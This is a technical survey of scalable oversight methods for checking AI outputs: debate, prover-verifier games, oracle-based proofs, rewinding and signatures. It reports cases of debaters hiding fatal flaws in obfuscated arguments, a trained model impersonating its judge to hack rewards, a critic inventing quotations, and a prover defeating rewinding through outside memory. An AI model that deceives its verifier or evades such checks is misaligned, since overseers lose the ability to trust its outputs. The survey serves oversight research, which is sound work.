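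*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) adapts the helpful and sneaky roles to models that search for evidence. The goal is to reduce the opposite error, rejecting correct answers when the evidence is noisy.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the legibility tax might shrink if one model solved the problem and another rewrote the solution for the verifier. Kim and Lee built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (February 2026). They trained a solver only for correct answers, then froze it. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's work without changing its answer, while a sneaky translator receives the correct answer and writes a convincing argument for a different one. The verifier learns from both translators' texts to tell right answers from wrong ones.

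Kim and Lee prove that the verifier-led Stackelberg equilibria of this game are exactly the cases where the translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts every correct translation, and no argument for a wrong answer can convince it. But the proof assumes that the verifier could classify every solution perfectly. Such a verifier could judge an answer without an explanation, so the theorem offers little assurance about a verifier much weaker than the solver.

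In practice, the decoupled system kept its accuracy. Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier, both old models by 2026. On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
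| Ordinary game with helpful and sneaky provers | 22.3% |

The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of separating the roles. The ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, and Kim and Lee name this as another possible cause of its low score. They found that the translations were shorter and better structured in later rounds, but did not test whether people could check them more accurately. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and 43% of the solver's answers were wrong, so users would still depend on the verifier to reject the wrong ones.

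## Debate, where the guarantee assumes an honest opponent

A verifier that questions a single prover has to find the flaws in a false claim by itself. In a debate, a second prover looks for them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems with a zero-sum game in which two debaters answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who wins. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may hold in some settings but not in others.

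"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater addresses only the point on which the opponent's last statement depends, without listing the beaches, the weather or the other destinations. A debate can therefore be short even when a full comparison would be very long.

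### Checking one step out of a million

Suppose Alice claims that a computation of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps ends in a certain state, and Bob disputes this. The judge can check one step but not all of them. Irving and colleagues describe a procedure for settling such a dispute.

1. Alice states what the computation had reached halfway through the disputed stretch.
2. Bob says which half contains a mistake.
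3. They repeat this on the half that Bob chose until a single step is left, and the judge checks that step.

Each round halves the stretch, so 20 rounds reduce it to one step. The table shows a debate in which Alice's account is correct up to step 699,999 and wrong after that.

| Round | Disputed stretch | Midpoint | Alice's account of the midpoint | Bob chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,048,576 | 524,288 | True | Second half |
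| 2 | 524,288 to 1,048,576 | 786,432 | False | First half |
| 3 | 524,288 to 786,432 | 655,360 | True | Second half |
| 4 | 655,360 to 786,432 | 720,896 | False | First half |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,998 to 700,000 | 699,999 | True | Second half |

The disputed stretch always begins with a true state and ends with a false one. If Alice gives the true midpoint, the second half fits this pattern, and if she gives a false one, the first half does. The last remaining step therefore leads from a true state to a false one, and the judge can see that it breaks the rules of the computation. If Alice's original claim is true and she answers honestly, both ends of every stretch are true whichever halves Bob picks, and the last step passes.

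Without Bob, the judge would have to choose the halves at random. Alice could confine her lie to one step, which the judge would then reach with probability 1 in 1,048,576.

Irving and colleagues prove that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, given a polynomial-time judge, polynomially many statements and optimal play by both debaters. Interactive proofs with a single prover can decide the same problems, but they rely on translating the computation into polynomials. Debate doesn't need this translation because the opposing debater points out the lie. A person can therefore judge the last step, which might be whether a clause in a contract is ambiguous.

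Optimal play may require an enormous amount of computation. A computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps takes only 100 rounds to debate, but an honest Alice has to begin by stating its state after 2⁹⁹ steps.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The protocols represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. The debaters can predict its answers, but only the judge's questions go to real people.

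Let T be the number of steps in the computation, S the memory it uses, and l the length of one question to a person. The bounds below ignore constant factors.

| Setting | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's answers are fixed | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Fixed answers, with cross-examination | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Answers vary by chance, with cross-examination | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

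The halving procedure achieves the bounds in the first row. Cross-examination lets the participants question separate copies of a debater, with no communication between the copies, and lets the judge read only selected parts of the debate. In the second protocol, Alice writes out the entire computation, Bob points to the place where he thinks she made a mistake, and the judge checks only that place.

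The third row allows for people who disagree or change their minds. Suppose Alice reviews studies on caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because of a flaw in its method. She has to state how likely a person is to agree that the flaw exists, say 75%. If Bob disputes that figure, the judge asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

K measures how much small errors matter. If every such probability changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result changes by less than K points. For some computations K is as large as T, because tiny errors at each step add up, and the protocol then doesn't reduce the number of questions. It does so only if K is well below the square root of T, which is 1,000 for a computation of a million steps.

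With K equal to 1, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million answers to the one disputed question. The theorem shows that this number does not grow with the length of the computation, but a practical system would need a much smaller constant.

### Who has to be honest

The definition of a debate protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues has two conditions, with c above one half and s below it:

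- Completeness: on every true claim, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: on every false claim, Alice wins with probability at most s, whatever she does, if Bob is honest.

When people's answers are fixed, c is 1 and s is 0. When their answers vary, c is 3/5 and s is 2/5, and repeating the debate widens the gap between them. The guarantee holds for every input and every dishonest debater if the other debater is honest and can find the flaw, and if the judge answers the last question correctly.

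In an interactive proof with one prover, soundness depends only on the verifier, but in a debate it also depends on Bob. If Bob overlooks the flaw, or would rather help Alice than win, the judge may accept a false claim, and the theorem does not bound how often this happens.

If a trained Bob misses the flaw in 1% of false claims, someone who can choose the claim can pick one of those. Repeating the debate will not help if Bob misses the same flaw every time. Both debaters may be copies of one model, and could then easily share such a blind spot. The worst-case guarantee for the judge thus requires a worst-case guarantee for Bob, which ordinary training does not provide.

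### A flaw that neither debater can find

Doubly-efficient debate also requires Alice to write an argument that a person could check step by step. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, such an argument can be much too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system itself can reach the answer in a few steps. Alice could instead give an outline and expand only the parts that Bob disputes, but then Bob has to know which parts to dispute.

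Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose Alice argues for a false conclusion in 1,000 plausible steps, exactly one of which is wrong. Bob has good evidence that the conclusion is false, but neither he nor Alice can tell which step is wrong. Bob can honestly say only that any particular step is 99.9% likely to be right. If the judge checks one step at random, the chance of finding the mistake is 0.1%. With 20 steps it is 2%, and the judge would have to check 500 to have an even chance. If the debate instead repeatedly halves the argument, ten rounds are enough to reduce 1,000 steps to one, but Bob has to guess which half contains the mistake each time, so he finds it about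 once in a thousand debates.

If the judge sided with Bob whenever an argument was this long, true conclusions that need a long argument could not win. Even when Alice's conclusion is true and all 1,000 steps are right, a dishonest Bob can insist that there is a mistake somewhere. The judge again has a long argument, a vague objection and a few checked steps that turn out to be right. But if the judge trusts such arguments after checking one step, the false conclusion wins 99.9% of the time.

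Random checks work much better when the conclusion can survive a few mistakes. If the conclusion would fail only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, 20 random checks would find a mistake in a false argument at least 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate is reliable only for arguments short enough or robust enough for random checks to work. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified with such arguments.

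A simple example of obfuscation comes from number theory. Alice claims that a number is prime, although it is the product of two very large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime. But to say which of her claims about the ranges is false, Bob would have to find a factor, and RSA encryption is secure only because this is infeasible for such numbers.

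Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, since Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The physics questions in their tests were more worrying because, as far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument that resembled an honest one for every question. The honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two had around 30 steps each when less than half complete, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to reach the right verdict.

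### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities instead of having to find the flaw, and Alice, the prover, has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
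3. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims that together decide whether it is true.
4. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in turn. A trusted random draw marks it true or false with that probability, and Bob can take earlier draws into account.
5. A fixed rule works out from the draws whether the claim comes out true, which counts as 1, or false, which counts as 0. This result determines the payoffs for the round.
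6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debaters return to step 2 with Bob's probability for it.
7. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the random draws.

Alice's payoff is Bob's probability minus the result if she said "too high", the result minus Bob's probability if she said "too low", and zero if she said "about right". Bob's payoff is the negative of hers. Suppose Bob gave the claim a probability of 90%, but his probabilities for the subclaims make it come out true only 60% of the time. Alice then gains 0.3 on average by saying "too high" and loses 0.3 by saying "too low", so she can profit from Bob's inconsistency only if she knows its direction.

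If Bob gives false probabilities, an honest Alice who knows the right answers can follow his largest error from claim to subclaim. Eventually either Bob switches to the truth and contradicts himself, or the human judgement contradicts him. Because the payoffs grow by a large constant factor each round, Alice's gain at that point outweighs any earlier losses.

Alice also receives a small payment at the start if a random draw with Bob's first probability matches her answer. When Bob's probabilities are good, this is almost all she can earn, so she does best by giving the answer most likely to be true.

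Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's figure is off by only 0.1. If she splits again in the same way, the error is at most 0.01, and after a third split, which gives 1,000 pieces in all, it is at most 0.001. Bob never finds the flaw, but Alice gains almost nothing from it. More generally, Bob only needs to give probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth.

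### What stability means and what the theorems show

Bob could also defeat an honest argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its subclaims. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the argument is stable, meaning that if the probability of each subclaim changes by less than ε, the probability of the main claim changes by less than ρε, where ρ is below 1. For example, if ε is 10% and ρ is one half, changing each subclaim's probability by less than ten percentage points changes the main claim's probability by less than five.

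An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true fails this test. If the probability of each subclaim falls from 100% to 91%, the probability that all ten are true falls to 39%. If the conclusion instead depends on a majority vote among eleven independent pieces of evidence, the same change lowers its probability by less than 0.02 percentage points.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an argument can be made stable in this way if every human judgement in it has enough independent supporting evidence, but the protocol cannot check whether the evidence is independent. Eleven witnesses who all read the same newspaper article may all make the same mistake, and a vote among them could support a false conclusion.

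They prove the following results:

- Completeness: if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is stable, honesty secures her a certain minimum payoff against every Bob.
- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice, there is a Bob with a comparable amount of computation who limits her average payoff to about that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. This holds even if her arguments are unstable and obfuscated.
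- Equilibrium: if Alice commits first and Bob responds, and nearly all questions have stable arguments whose subclaims Alice can answer, she is right with probability above 1 − 4ε at every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium.

With ε at 1%, Alice's mean accuracy is above 96% on questions from the stated distribution. The paper acknowledges that its results are average-case and do not show that the judge can identify the correct debater on every question. Prover-estimator debate removes doubly-efficient debate's requirement that the whole argument be written out, but it also loses that protocol's guarantee for every input.

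The stability assumption also limits which true claims can win. A valid mathematical proof may depend on every step being correct, so Bob can defeat it with the same low probabilities he would use against an obfuscated argument, and the protocol does not distinguish the two cases. The protocol favours conclusions with enough independent support to survive some doubt about each part.

The guarantee also faces practical obstacles. The proof constructs Bob's strategy using a procedure that requires the right answers, so it shows that a good Bob exists but not that training would find one. The bound on his computation also contains a factor of 4^q, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor does not grow with the length of the question, but if ε is 10% and the full argument's length is the square of the question's length, the formula gives a q in the thousands, and the factor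 has thousands of digits.

### Experiments with judges and debaters

Experiments on debate mostly report the judge's mean accuracy rather than its worst-case loss. In a 2024 paper, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judge could not read, and debate improved the judge's accuracy. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Both teams sometimes sampled several arguments and kept the most persuasive, but neither trained the debaters.

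In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters by having a model debate itself about stories hidden from the judge. The judge became more accurate as the debaters became more skilful. According to a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the judge in an earlier experiment had believed a model arguing alone about 90% of the time. Arnesen's team therefore trained a better-calibrated judge, which made the comparison with debate fairer.

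Later experiments with untrained debaters tested human judges on subjects where many people start out wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised average accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while advice from a single AI system lowered it by 1.3%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges' average accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Guessing between two statements would give 50%, so even the average accuracy after debate is far from what the theorems describe.

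Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Some of this variation may depend on whether the critic has more knowledge than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of untrained models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, and a critic, which could agree with it, assessed it for a weaker judge. In three pairs, the judge became noticeably better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and accepted wrong ones 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often.

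In the other two pairs, debate had no clear effect. The critic was hardly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. The theorems assume that Bob can find the flaw, whereas this experiment measured how well the critic found flaws. Elasky and colleagues report false acceptances and false rejections separately, which is more informative than accuracy alone, but these rates are still averages over problems.

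Researchers can test how debate holds up under optimisation with little compute by selecting among a model's outputs instead of training it. The research group Arcadia Alignment did this with 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution, all written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge preferred raised the judge's scores but lowered the share of chosen solutions that were correct. Adding a critic stopped this decline.

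Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques brought no further gain on average, but it made a significant difference on some individual problems. The group's main results are averages, although it also looked at problems individually.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. One model learned to play both roles, writing solutions as Alice and criticising them as Bob. The judge was a weaker model that stayed fixed during training. The researchers compared this with training Alice alone against the same judge.

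Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She began to impersonate the judge, and by 60% of the way through training she did so in almost all her messages. With Bob, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Her peak without Bob was 72.6%, and a model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

However, Bob did not become an honest opponent. The experimenters instructed him to confirm correct solutions, but he earned the highest reward when the judge rejected Alice's answer. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later. In preliminary runs without a word limit, he wrote at great length and won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the experimenters weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, Bob invented quotations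 from Alice's solution.

They also tried rewarding Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whether Alice was right or wrong. He learned this only slowly, although a separate test showed he could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Rewarding a debater for winning can therefore make the other debater more accurate without producing the honest opponent the theorems assume. Kenton and colleagues measured Alice's accuracy and the judge's reliability over a set of problems, so a few problems on which Bob always missed the mistake would hardly have changed either figure.

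## Checking a single prover when the task depends on human judgment

In a debate, an honest opponent would help the judge by pointing out the flaw in a false claim, but training does not reliably produce honest opponents. Sumcheck needs no opponent, but it cannot check tasks in which a step is a human judgment. Three papers from the second half of 2026 look for other assumptions under which a verifier can check a single prover on such tasks.

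### People and databases as oracles

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of training a language model to write long legal contracts. A contract is good if people would approve its passages, but paying an expert to read a whole contract for a single training label would be very expensive. Much of the task is ordinary computation, such as dividing the contract into passages and combining the verdicts on them, and a person is needed only for the verdicts themselves.

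Chen and colleagues therefore model the task as a computation with an oracle, as in doubly-efficient debate. The oracle can also stand for a database, such as the web, that the verifier should query as little as possible. The oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and that answer is correct by definition, so the guarantees concern whether the prover reports people's judgements faithfully, not whether those judgements are wise.

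Sumcheck fails on such a task because its final check would require asking people questions that have no meaning outside the algebra. Inventing answers does not help, because they would have to lie on the same low-degree polynomial as the answers to the real questions. Richard Chang and colleagues proved in 1994 that no other protocol can fully fix this, because a single prover can no longer prove everything in PSPACE when all parties can query a random oracle.

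A proof relativizes if its guarantee still holds when all parties can query any oracle. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, whom Chen and colleagues quote, holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. A verifier can query human judgment, but nobody can rewrite that judgment as polynomials. This is a rule of thumb, and a proof that does not relativize still works where an exact verifier exists, as it does for greatest common divisors. Debate relativizes because the judge only has to put the last disputed question to a person.

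### When one wrong answer changes the result

Suppose the task is to determine whether an oracle answers yes to an odd number of a million yes-or-no questions. Changing any one answer changes the output. If the true number is even, a prover can claim it is odd by picking one question at random, flipping its answer, and otherwise behaving as an honest prover would if the flipped answer were correct. Unless the verifier asks the oracle that question, everything it sees is consistent with a true claim.

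If the verifier accepts true claims at least two thirds of the time and false ones at most one third, it must ask the changed question with probability at least one third. Because the prover chose that question at random, the verifier has to ask at least a third of the million questions on average. A longer conversation with the prover doesn't help, because the lying prover sends the same messages as an honest one.

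*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. For any running time t, there are t-step computations with a random oracle for which the verifier's number of oracle queries must grow in proportion to t. This holds even if the protocol is interactive or only computationally sound.

The theorem leaves open several cases where checking could still work. It shows only that some computations are hard to check, and it applies to a random oracle, whose answers have no pattern. It also assumes an ordinary prover that remembers the whole conversation.

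### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues consider robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Suppose 10,000 people judge whether a summary is fair, and the output is the majority view. If 6,000 say yes, a prover has to misreport at least 1,000 answers, or 10%, to remove the majority.

Suppose that a false output requires more than 1% of the answers to be wrong. The verifier picks answers at random from the prover's list and puts the same questions to the oracle. Each check misses the wrong answers with probability below 0.99, so the chance that q checks miss them all is below

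0.99^q

If a false output requires 1% of the answers to be wrong, the verifier has a 0.992% chance of accepting it after 459 checks and less than a one-in-a-million chance after 1,375. These chances are the same whether the computation uses a hundred thousand answers or a billion, but they depend heavily on the robustness. If a false output requires 10% of the answers to be wrong, 44 checks bring the chance below 1%, but if it requires only 0.1%, the verifier needs 4,603.

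Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption, because people make mistakes and an output that one mistake could reverse would not mean much. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But redundancy does not always work against a prover that can choose where to lie.

Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and a single bad passage makes the whole contract unacceptable, so the task is not robust. Having 11 people judge each passage and taking the majority answer guards against occasional human errors, but a prover can still hide one bad passage by falsifying only six of the 11,000 answers. To have a 99% chance of finding at least one of the six, the verifier would have to check about 5,900 answers. Asking one person about each passage would take only 1,000 judgments. Chen and colleagues leave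 open the general question of which tasks redundancy can make robust.

A task can also fail to be robust because later questions depend on earlier answers. The definition of robustness counts an answer as wrong only if it is wrong for the question actually asked. If the first question is which country's law governs the contract, one lie about it can lead to a thousand irrelevant questions, all answered correctly. The final output may then be completely different even though only one answer is wrong, so the task is not robust, however many other questions it includes.

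### Binding the prover to its answers

Random checks work only if the prover has fixed its list of answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise, the prover can claim a false output and then give the true answer to every question the verifier picks. All 459 checks will pass, because the prover never committed to a complete list in which 1% of the answers were wrong.

One protocol by Chen and colleagues uses a hash tree to bind the prover to the list. The prover applies a hash function to each entry, then to pairs of the results, and so on until a single short string remains. The protocol has four steps.

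1. The prover carries out the task, lists every question with its answer, and sends the final string of the hash tree.
2. It proves that it knows a list that produces this string and leads to the claimed output. An ordinary argument system can do this, because the list supplies all the oracle's answers.
3. The verifier picks entries at random. The prover reveals them, along with the hashes that connect them to the final string. In a list of a million entries, each needs about 20 hashes.
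4. The verifier puts the revealed questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.

To change an entry after the first step, the prover would have to find two inputs with the same hash. The guarantee therefore covers only provers that cannot break the hash function. If the computation tolerates up to 1% wrong answers, the protocol makes 200 checks. When more than 1% of the answers are wrong, the checks fail to detect this at most 13.4% of the time. Repeating the protocol lowers this probability.

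Another of their protocols holds even against provers with unlimited computing power. It replaces the hash tree with proofs of proximity and, where later questions depend on earlier answers, with checksums. A checksum is a string that differs for any two lists close to the same original, so it ties the prover to one of them. The verifier does more work in this protocol, because it asks more questions when the task has more stages that depend on one another, and its computation grows with the size of the task.

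In all these checks, the prover's answers must exactly match the oracle's. An honest prover therefore needs people's real answers or extremely good predictions of them. If a model predicted the answers and got one in 1,000 wrong, a verifier making 459 checks would find at least one error, and so reject a correct output, 37% of the time.

### Oracles with algebraic structure

Chen and colleagues also drop the robustness assumption in return for an oracle that a low-degree polynomial can represent. The prover commits to two polynomials, G for the questions and F for the answers, so that G(7) is the seventh question and F(7) its answer. It proves that these questions and answers lead to the claimed output. The verifier then picks a random point u in the field and checks with a single oracle query that

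F(u) = O(G(u))

where O is the oracle's polynomial. If even one of the listed answers is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials and agree at very few points. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the chance of picking such a point is at most about 3 × 10⁻³¹. As with the hash tree, the guarantee covers only provers that cannot break the cryptography behind the commitment.

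The verifier makes its single query at a random point in the field, and a person cannot answer it. A standard formula extends a database to such points, but the value at a random point generally depends on every entry. The verifier would need a trusted party to compute it, which might take as long as reading the whole database. Chen and colleagues regard the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

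Their protocols also require the verifier to have a description of the computation the prover should carry out. People can describe how to count votes on a summary, but they may have no procedure for deciding whether a research plan is promising. One of the paper's open questions is how to verify tasks that people don't know how to do.

### Rewinding the prover

Cryptographic commitments suit a prover that runs on someone else's computer. A developer checking its own AI model has more control, because it can save the model's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state so the model has no memory of the question. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use this to build what they call rewindable interactive proofs.

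Suppose a model has finished its list of answers and the verifier saves the model's state. The verifier asks for entry 17, restores the state, asks for entry 40,312, and so on. If the saved state includes the source of the model's random choices, each reply depends only on that state and the request. The model's replies to all possible requests therefore form a fixed table, even though nobody has written it down. The model can give a false answer for entry 17, but whether it does so cannot depend on what else the verifier asks.

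Older protocols cross-check an answer with a second prover for the same purpose, but a cross-check often misses an inconsistency, so the verifier has to repeat it many times. Rewinding avoids this problem because every reply comes from the fixed table.

The guarantee fails if the model has any memory that the verifier does not restore. A model that can write to a file could record the request for entry 17, read the note after the verifier restores its state, and adapt its next reply. Guan and colleagues state that storage outside the saved state breaks soundness. For an AI agent with tools, the verifier would have to restore everything the agent can write to or cut off its access. A customer who uses a model through a company's website cannot do either, and would have to trust the company to rewind the model properly.

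Under this condition, the guarantee holds against provers with unlimited computing power and needs no cryptography. The prover encodes a record of the whole computation so that any change to the record alters the encoding in many places. The verifier checks that the record leads to the claimed output, then recovers a few randomly chosen questions and answers from it and puts those questions to the oracle. After the verifier has read the description of the computation once, its running time grows roughly with the length of the input and output and with the number of checks, regardless of the size of the computation.

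The protocol also needs robustness only on the input in question, whereas Chen and colleagues require it on every input. A majority vote can therefore qualify when the result is clear, though not when the votes are almost equal. But the protocol does not test whether an input qualifies, so a prover could exploit a verifier that wrongly assumed a clear majority.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

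Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The oracle was a small classifier that takes only six pixels of an image as input and identifies the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. For a given image and digit, the computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels and output whether more than half of its predictions were that digit. The number of predictions ranged from 256 to 2²⁶ (about 67 million).

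With a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, the verifier made a median of 76 oracle queries for the smallest computations and 80 for the largest. Carrying out the largest computations directly would have taken 67 million queries.

So few queries were enough because the computations were very robust. At every size, the median share of guesses that could change without affecting the output was between 30% and 32%. By the same formula, a computation that tolerated changes to only 1% of the guesses would have needed 2,828 queries. The experimenters chose images to suit the protocol, taking the first 50 for which the smallest computation recognised the right digit and tolerated changes to at least an eighth of the guesses. The results therefore do not show how often real tasks are this robust.

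A verifier could have estimated these majorities without a prover by looking at about as many randomly chosen guesses as it checked. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the protocol is needed when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, which their test computations did not do. The prover was a program written for the protocol, and the reported runs used only honest provers, so the soundness error was derived mathematically rather than measured against provers that tried to cheat.

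The savings in computing time were smaller than the savings in queries. The verifier became faster than direct computation only above about seven million guesses, and at the largest size it took about an eighth of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct computation. But each query in the experiment was a lookup in a table of the classifier's guesses prepared in advance, which takes almost no time. If each query required a person's attention, the number of queries would matter far more.

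In a second experiment, on a computation without an oracle, Guan and colleagues compared rewinding with the hash commitments of Flock, an existing proof system. Rewinding made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast, partly because the rewindable version can use weaker security settings. It can do so because a prover under the verifier's control gets only one attempt per run and cannot search for a favourable hash.

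### Signed answers

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) avoids both robustness and rewinding by having the oracle sign its answers. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. For example, a doctor would sign each medical judgement together with the question it answers.

The prover collects the signed answers and proves to the verifier that it has a complete record of the computation, that the record leads to the claimed output, and that every signature is valid. Checking this record doesn't require an oracle, so existing argument systems can handle it. To get a false output accepted, the prover would have to forge a signature or break the argument system. The proof covers every answer and not just a sample, so the guarantee holds even when one wrong answer could reverse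 the output.

The verifier needs only a public key from the oracle. Signatures save the verifier time, but experts must still answer every question in the computation, because the prover cannot replace a signed answer with a prediction. The verifier must also trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key secret. The method requires a fixed answer to each question, because if the signer gave different answers on different days, the prover could choose whichever suited it.

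Chiesa and colleagues were mainly interested in privacy. Suppose a company claims that an AI system has designed a molecule that passes a series of laboratory tests, and a potential partner wants to check the claim without learning the molecule's structure. Without signatures, the partner can rule out invented results only by having the laboratory test the molecule, which reveals the structure.

Chiesa and colleagues turn this into a proof that, with a random oracle, some computations have no protocol that is both sound and private, even if the verifier can run for as long as the computation takes or somewhat longer. Adding a debate opponent does not help. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it, and if only one knows it, the opponent and the judge together face the same problem as a single verifier. Signatures avoid the problem because the partner can check that a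 result is genuine without submitting the molecule. The laboratory still sees the structure, so the company must trust it with the secret.

### The protocols compared

Every protocol in the table assumes that the verifier follows its procedure and that the oracle's answers are correct. ε is the share of wrong answers that a computation tolerates. The complexities omit constant and logarithmic factors. The debate entry is for the version with cross-examination and fixed human answers.

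| Protocol | Who else must be trusted | Inputs covered | Provers covered | Verifier's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck | Nobody | All, but only for tasks without an oracle | All | One short polynomial per variable and one evaluation |
| Doubly-efficient debate | An opponent that can find the flaw and will report it | All | Any dishonest debater | A constant number of questions to people |
| Chen and colleagues, with checksums | Nobody | All, if the task is robust on every input | All | 1/ε questions for each stage of dependent questions; computing time grows with the task |
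| Chen and colleagues, with a hash tree | Nobody | All, if the task is robust on every input | Those that cannot break the hash function | 1/ε questions; computing time grows with the input length and 1/ε |
| Chen and colleagues, with a low-degree oracle | Whoever evaluates the oracle's polynomial | All | Those that cannot break the commitment | One oracle query, at a random field point |
| Guan and colleagues, with rewinding | Whoever restores the prover's state | Those on which the task is robust | All that have no memory outside the saved state | 1/ε questions, after reading the task's description once |
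| Chiesa and colleagues, with signatures | The signer | All | Those that cannot forge signatures or break the hash function | No questions, but people must answer all of the prover's |

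## Verifiers that make mistakes in their own checks

All the protocols compared above assume that the verifier carries out its procedure without error. A program can meet this assumption, but a person may misread a table, and a language model may overlook an obvious mistake. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026), Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc work out how much soundness remains when the verifier sometimes makes mistakes in its own checks.

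In their protocol, a person questions a language model about one fixed claim, for example that a conference schedule has no conflicts.

1. The reviewer sets a limit δ on the probability of accepting a false claim and a maximum number of rounds. An evidence value starts at 1.
2. In each round, the reviewer chooses a check, the model supplies the details it requires, and the reviewer carries it out.
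3. If the check fails, the reviewer rejects the claim. If it passes, the reviewer multiplies the evidence value by 1/p, where p is an upper bound on the probability that a false claim passes this check.
4. The reviewer accepts the claim once the evidence value reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if the rounds run out first.

The reviewer can also ask for clarification, which uses up a round but adds no evidence.

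The bound p depends on two numbers. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and c the lowest probability that the reviewer carries the check out correctly. Then

p = 1 − c(1 − q)

This formula assumes that a false claim passes every check the reviewer gets wrong. If q is one half and c is 98%, then p is 51%, and each pass roughly doubles the evidence value. With δ at 5%, the reviewer needs a value of at least 20. The value is about 15 after four passes and about 29 after five, so the reviewer accepts after the fifth.

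### Why the reviewer can adapt and stop early

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for every false claim and every strategy of the model, the evidence value has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. This property is called anytime-valid soundness because it holds no matter when the reviewer stops.

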